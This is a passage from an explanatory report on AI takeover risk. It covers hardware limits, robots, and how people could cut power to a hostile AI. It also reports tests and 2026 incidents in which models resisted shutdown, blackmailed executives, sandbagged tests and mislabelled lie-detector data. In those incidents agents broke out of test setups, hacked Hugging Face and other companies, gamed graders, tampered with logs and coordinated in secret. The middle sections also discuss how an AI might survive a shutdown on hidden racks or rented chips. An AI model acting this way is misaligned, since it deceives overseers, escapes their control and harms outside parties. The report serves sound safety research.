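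The model is more useful for thinking about a sudden intelligence explosion. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from general AI to superintelligence in 0.45 years. Even at Epoch AI's rate, computing capacity would grow only 1.7-fold in that time, so avoiding a delay would require a headroom of about 58 at the start. The faster software improves, the more likely hardware is to limit progress. This conclusion depends on the hundredfold requirement, for which there is no evidence either way. A superintelligence that could run on the same computers as its predecessor would not face this delay.

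### Robots

To stop depending on people, an AI would need machines that can do the physical work people do. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time.

That is impressive for a real factory, but it means one failure in every 25 attempts. A robot that handled a part every minute would fail two or three times an hour and would have less than a 2% chance of handling 100 parts in a row without a mistake. If it noticed every failure and could retry with the same odds, it would succeed within two attempts 99.8% of the time. How much the failure rate matters therefore depends largely on whether the failures are harmless fumbles or dropped parts that stop the line.

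General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is surprisingly good for a model not built specifically for robots, but the simulation left out the need to replace parts such as motors.

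Neither result comes close to showing that robots could run a supply chain. Packing parts is one job in one factory, and people designed the line, delivered the parts and maintained the robot. A supply chain also includes rare repairs on machines that may be 30 years old and poorly documented. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the field's challenge as moving from narrow automation to more general skills, and notes that researchers have not yet agreed on the core challenges.

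An AI would not need humanoid robots for everything. Automated vehicles already move silicon wafers around chip factories, and people mostly maintain and adjust the equipment. The work that is hard to automate may therefore be a fairly small share of the total, but it is still necessary, because a chip factory without maintenance soon stops making usable chips.

### How fast robot industry could grow

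If robots could build factories that make more robots, industry could grow like a population. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) and expect it to unfold in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Second, robots replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology. Third, very small machines might eventually copy themselves much faster.

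It would be extraordinary for the number of robots to double every year, turning a million into a billion in ten years. If each doubling took three years, the same growth would take 30 years, leaving people far more time to react. The first stage also relies entirely on human workers, who can refuse to take part if they realise what they are building.

The main criticism is that a system can copy itself only as fast as its slowest essential part can be made. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. A robot economy that had to build new chip factories at that speed could not double every year unless it used fewer chips per robot. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to very rapid growth, including physical bottlenecks and regulation. They concluded that such growth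 is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it isn't justified.

Davidson and Hadshar could reply that many of today's delays come from permits, queues and a shortage of skilled workers rather than physics. The growth of data centres partly supports this. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But data centres are growing this quickly by drawing turbines, chips and electricians from the rest of the economy. A small industry can do that for years, but the economy as a whole has no outside supply to draw on. World electricity use grew by 3% in 2025, while data centres' use grew by 17%.

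### Cutting the power

The obvious response to a hostile AI is to switch it off. Its largest data centres are few, and they are easy to find because Epoch AI can identify them from space by their cooling equipment. They would also be hard to defend, and the IEA notes that data centres have already been targets in conflict zones.

Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, because some sites have their own supply. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas-fired generators at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, and 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries. A site with gas generators can keep running without the grid, but it still needs a gas pipeline, which people can shut off.

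Worn-out chips would be a much slower constraint. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If all those faults had been permanent, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate, and more than 60% would still have worked after five years. So a boycott by chipmakers would stop a hostile AI from growing, but the AI could keep running for years on the chips it already had.

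An AI might need much less hardware in future because efficiency is improving. The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues more cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. If energy use also fell fourfold a year, a job that needs a gigawatt today would need about one megawatt after five years, which is much easier to hide.

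Part of that saving comes from better chips, which the AI would have to get from somebody. NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300 at one high-speed setting, but an AI limited to old machines would not benefit. More efficient software would still help it. If algorithms alone make computation three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same job would need about four megawatts after five years.

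Greater efficiency would help an AI survive much more than it would help it win, because its opponents would benefit from the same progress unless it kept its discoveries secret. An AI hiding on one megawatt would face defenders who could run similar systems on a thousand times as much power. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that cheap access to older abilities may not be enough in a contest, where each side needs the best models available.

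An AI system might survive the shutdown of every large data centre if it had copied itself to a few racks elsewhere, and it could still matter at that size. A single rack of 72 GB300 chips uses about 153 kilowatts, which an ordinary diesel generator can supply, and could run about 4,100 agents on the assumptions above.

**Payment and persuasion.** Karnofsky suggested that an AI could also pay for its hardware. SemiAnalysis puts the retail price of renting a GB300 at $5 an hour. Split among 57.5 agents, that is about 9 cents an hour each, or $760 a year. An agent that earned more than this from online work could cover its rent, and the hardware provider might never learn that the customer was an AI. The experiments on persuasion suggest that an AI could also win over some of the people it needed.

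An AI could plausibly rent a rack or two of chips without being noticed, but renting a gigawatt's worth would be much harder. A deal for half a million chips involves lawyers and bank checks and attracts a great deal of attention. The owner could also turn the chips off, and a government could order it to. Hardware is also in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, so an AI would have to outbid a growing number of paying customers. People who knowingly supplied the AI would be a bigger problem, especially if they ran a country. An army could then guard its power stations, and its opponents would have to defeat a state to cut off the electricity.

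People may also be unwilling to switch off an AI they depend on. Suppose that turning it off would cost the economy $1 trillion, and that leaving it on risks a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. Turning it off is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If hospitals, banks and grid operators come to rely on the AI, so that turning it off costs $20 trillion, the chance has to exceed 20%. An AI that gave only faint signs of danger could then stay on without interfering with its off switch, because people might put the chance of disaster below 20%.

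This reply gets stronger every year, and it doesn't assume that the AI has superhuman ability. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, mostly because of AI, and the IEA expects that spending to rise another 75% in 2026. The companies' owners and lenders would resist a shutdown. For now, though, AI depends on people more than they depend on it. No AI has ever run without people, who were running hospitals and power grids without language models until a few years ago.

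The disruption also depends on how much AI people have to turn off. Replacing one model with another causes little disruption if the second is trustworthy, and OpenAI's staff quickly switched to other models when the company restricted some of them in August 2026. Turning off all advanced AI at once would be far more disruptive, but might be necessary if nobody knew which systems were safe. Hospitals regularly test their backup generators by running on them. Companies and governments could similarly practise working for a day without AI, to learn what fails while they can still turn it off without much disruption.

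## Behavioural tests and incidents

Practising for a shutdown helps only if the AI lets people shut it down. In theory, a system with a goal has a reason to prevent any shutdown that would keep it from reaching that goal. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models act this way, mostly in simulated offices and computer systems. Evidence from outside simulations came in 2026, when AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests.

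### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, an independent research group, gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that in the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown and kept working in 79 of 100 runs in which it had no instruction to allow the shutdown. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow it.

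Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade then tested 13 models in more than 100,000 runs. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when not instructed to comply. Adding the instruction cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else.

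Other accounts of the same research give much higher figures. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how people could legally and technically halt AI agents, cites resistance rates of up to 97% for some models that had explicit instructions to allow shutdown. Chin puts Grok 4 at about 90% under the strongest wording. These accounts may describe different versions of the prompt, since *SurvAIval* notes that moving the instruction within the prompt changes how often models resist.

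**The reply from Google DeepMind.** Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argued that the models were confused about their orders. Somebody had told them to finish the maths and also to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

| What the model knew | Complied at once |
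|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying took priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown would come after it finished the maths | 100% |

Any action other than immediate compliance counted as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The clearer instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

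Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, including in 89% of the failed runs in the second version. One participant in the discussion compared this to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that the announcement is part of the game.

These results are strong evidence against an innate wish to survive, at least in those models. They are much weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, as critics pointed out in comments on the post. His chess robot also resists shutdown only so that it can keep playing chess, and Premise 3 requires no other motive. The experiment does show that a clear order could override this motive in 2025. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not expect their wording to work everywhere, and an operator has to foresee a conflict before writing an instruction about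 it.

### Threats of replacement

In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's emails. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. In a more extreme version, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

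Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have exactly the same aims. A system that cared only about its goals should accept such a successor if it believes the description. Some models did not believe it, which is a small example of the successor problem. Others immediately stated that self-preservation was critical, or reasoned that because they had served the company well, their removal must be bad for it. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

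The blackmail scenario was deliberately contrived. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was 55.1% when it described the events as real, but only 6.5% when it called them a test. This is evidence against the idea that the whole result came from the model treating the scenario as fiction and playing the villain. It is not conclusive, because the experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, and a model already inclined to blackmail may be less likely to mention a test.

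Anthropic later found a partial explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. The training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely included tasks with tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about hostile machines. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

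They then tried to train the behaviour away. Training on examples of an AI simply declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios cut the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's reasons for declining cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test.

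A score of zero for misbehaviour on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on scenarios like those in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without removing much of it.

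### What the newer tests found

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on routine office tasks instead of dramatic scenarios. The tasks included submitting an analysis before a computer shut down and keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

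Blocking the official procedure had the biggest effect on how often models broke the rules. They did so in 4 of 210 runs when the procedure was open and in 37 when it was blocked. Neither telling them that the task was critical nor adding a threat to their existence made a difference. In most of the cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined, the agent had tried the official procedure first. This looks like an employee cutting corners under pressure rather than a system protecting itself.

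*SurvAIval* (November 2026) tested agents on decisions about themselves, such as handing work to a replacement, giving up computing power or reporting their own faults. Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in 70% of those cases the human never got what they needed. Self-preservation rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Company size and release date do not explain the spread very well, since Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61% and Claude Opus 5.5 was among the lowest.

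The 26.4% is much higher than the 5.1% partly because *SurvAIval* defines resistance more broadly, counting stalling and objecting before obeying. Haiku 5.5 often just handed the decision back to the human, which many employers would welcome. The simulated human also went silent after delegating the decision, so an agent could prevent a shutdown by forgetting about it. When the shutdown would happen unless someone stopped it, agents resisted slightly more often but prevented it less than half the time they tried, so a switch that doesn't need the agent's help is the better design.

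The most informative comparisons changed only who would bear the cost:

- Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.
- When agents labelled examples for training a lie detector, they mislabelled deceptive ones in 21% of runs if the detector would monitor them, and in 7% if it would monitor another agent or a human.
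- A coding agent resisted its own removal in 10% of runs. The figure rose to 54% when its memory also held the only copy of a clinic's notes.

The first two comparisons are the best evidence so far that some models act to protect themselves and not only their task. The clinic example instead suggests concern for people who would lose something. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of all self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. These stated reasons may not be the true ones. But when the threat was restriction instead of deletion, self-preservation cases that cited the agent's own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while those that cited the task did not change.

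Agents can also act on objections unrelated to survival. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had to run an experiment it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Several other models interfered but told the team, and ten of the twelve models never interfered in secret. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

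### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to Chan and colleagues, the test involved roughly 1,200 agents. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents turned a shared software store into a message board, where they swapped discoveries and divided up work. They found previously unknown flaws that gave them internet access. Some then searched for answers on the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and took complete control of one. From 13 to 19 July, agents also attacked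 OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

The incident caused limited harm. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, internal passwords, a database and some stores of source code among the things the agents reached. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it shipped. OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert, and told Hugging Face what had happened.

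OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signals, and OpenAI admits that one of its teams had noticed the message board in late May. The company wiped the board in early July without understanding what it was, and agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI had also not turned on the monitors it used elsewhere. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

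Nearly all the evidence suggests that the agents were trying to pass the exam rather than to survive. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that within four hours agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days trying to fool the scoring program and tried to tamper with logs. Many believed that the program would reject a right answer reached by the wrong method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so much of the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

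In this incident, agents pursued a task recklessly and behaved in two ways that the theory of instrumental goals would predict. Some stopped working on their own exercises and gathered passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. There was also an attempt to alter logs, which would have evaded oversight whatever its motive. OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident (cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals), which do not include avoiding shutdown.

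The independent evidence has a gap, however. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 7 to 13 July. That leaves out most of the week when agents were taking over OpenAI's own machines, and one would look there first for signs of self-preservation.

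### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and it found four incidents of its own. All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner, in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error gave it access.

| Model | What it did | Harm and ending |
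|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of company data; did not stop in any of four runs after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | Fifteen real systems ran it, and Claude entered a security company's database; the library's own defences removed the package after about an hour |
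| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the others |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic treated the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, and judged that Claude had been wrong, "arguably reasonably", about where it was. By September the company had changed its mind, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

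Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that they were real, it carried on attacking, and it stood down only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise it as real. This also bears on premise 1, because the model could have caught its error, but its interest in finishing the task seems to have stopped it from doing so. Its reasoning was persuasive enough that one of Anthropic's new monitors accepted that nothing was real and would have missed the attack.

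The four cases show recklessness but not self-preservation. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, and one model tried to quit. The cases also count against the human defenders in premise 7, because the two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

### The British test

On 28 July, while both companies were still dealing with their own incidents, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been running a routine test of hacking ability, with internet access and some safety filters off. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

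In the worst incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Agents also created false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). The institute knows of no real-world harm. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the test exercises incorrectly and that they had no apparent solution.

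AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the improvement may not carry over to real life. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The agent used deception to carry out a task, and again nothing suggests that it was trying to keep itself running.

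All three accounts involve a task with no honest solution, or none within the agent's reach. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the honest route also raised the rate of rule-breaking more than any other change. Developers can therefore address this, for instance by rewarding agents that report an impossible task and stop, which OpenAI has begun to do. But real work includes many tasks that nobody knows are impossible. A system that never gives up is also a more dangerous opponent than one that only tries to avoid being switched off, because people would have to overcome its persistence whenever they opposed it, not only when they tried to shut it down.

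### Skill against working companies

The incidents are evidence of skill as well as recklessness. OpenAI says that on 11 July its agents used two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain passwords and run commands. By the next day, they had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters. Anthropic's models used less sophisticated methods, getting in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

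Tests of hacking have become harder as models have improved. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 exercises, and later added tests of whether a model can find unreported flaws. In July, there were still 198 other exercises that no OpenAI model had solved. This suggests that models' hacking ability was still limited, although some of these exercises may have no known solution.

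The conditions favoured the agents. They ran without the full safeguards of the released models, and Anthropic's agents reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open by mistake. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. A human team that spotted the intruder could have changed passwords or disconnected machines, but it is hard to say how much this would have helped. Hugging Face was a working company, yet the agents moved through its systems for days, and some victims of Anthropic's agents never noticed the intrusion. People did stop the OpenAI agents, though, once they understood what was happening. The incidents show that AI agents can break into working companies, but it remains unclear whether they could beat an alert security team with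 comparable AI.

### Coordination without a plan

Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of AIs assumed that they would cooperate against people. The Hugging Face incident is the closest thing to a test of that assumption, though it was unplanned. Agents that were not supposed to be in contact shared what they knew and waited for one another's signals. There were so many agents that this did not require a widespread inclination to misbehave. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in a thousand chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would do so was about 70%, and any other agent could then find it.

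OpenAI reports that agents also began to influence one another's reasoning through these messages, and that soon afterwards agents stuck on their own exercises started looking for answers on outside services. Severe forms of unauthorised communication had already become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI believes this behaviour developed from training that allowed agents to work together.

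A habit such as cheating can spread through a group of agents even if most of them resist it. Suppose, for illustration, that each cheating agent is in touch with three honest ones and wins over 40% of them. Each cheater then produces 1.2 new ones on average, so the cheating keeps spreading. At 30%, each produces only 0.9, and the cheating dies out. Testing one agent alone is therefore a risky way to judge a group.

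Agents can imitate one another without forming an alliance. OpenAI's agents interfered with one another and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few destroyed data to stop others from moving it. One agent decided that an attack would be wrong, then dropped its objection when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A group so easily led could do a great deal of damage, but the people trying to stop it could also deceive it with a false message.

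### From computers to other fields

Hacking gives an AI quick, clear feedback, which war and medicine mostly lack, and software can carry out every part of a hack. The runs in Anthropic's four cases each lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a very large number of attempts. The incidents are therefore good evidence for premise 5 in cyberspace but weak evidence for it in war, medicine or energy.

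These episodes also offer a small test of how well skill at hacking carries over to fraud. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number and failed at all of them, then found a free service that didn't require one. The agents in the British test invented people to put pressure on a maintainer, but there is no sign that the maintainer gave in. There are only two episodes, and as far as we know neither model was trained in fraud, but they suggest that a system can be excellent at hacking and still be mediocre at fraud.

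Power grids, hospitals and armies run on software, so an AI that could enter their networks might gain access that it could not win by persuasion or force. Entering a network would not guarantee lasting control, since people can usually disconnect a machine, repair it or run it by hand. Chan and colleagues add that online defenders may be able to use AI to keep pace with attackers, which is harder where protection depends on physical work, as with vaccines.

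Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since built simulated exercises based on the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 attack, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about what the results mean for real systems.

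Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days investigators had at OpenAI. It lets METR read records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information.
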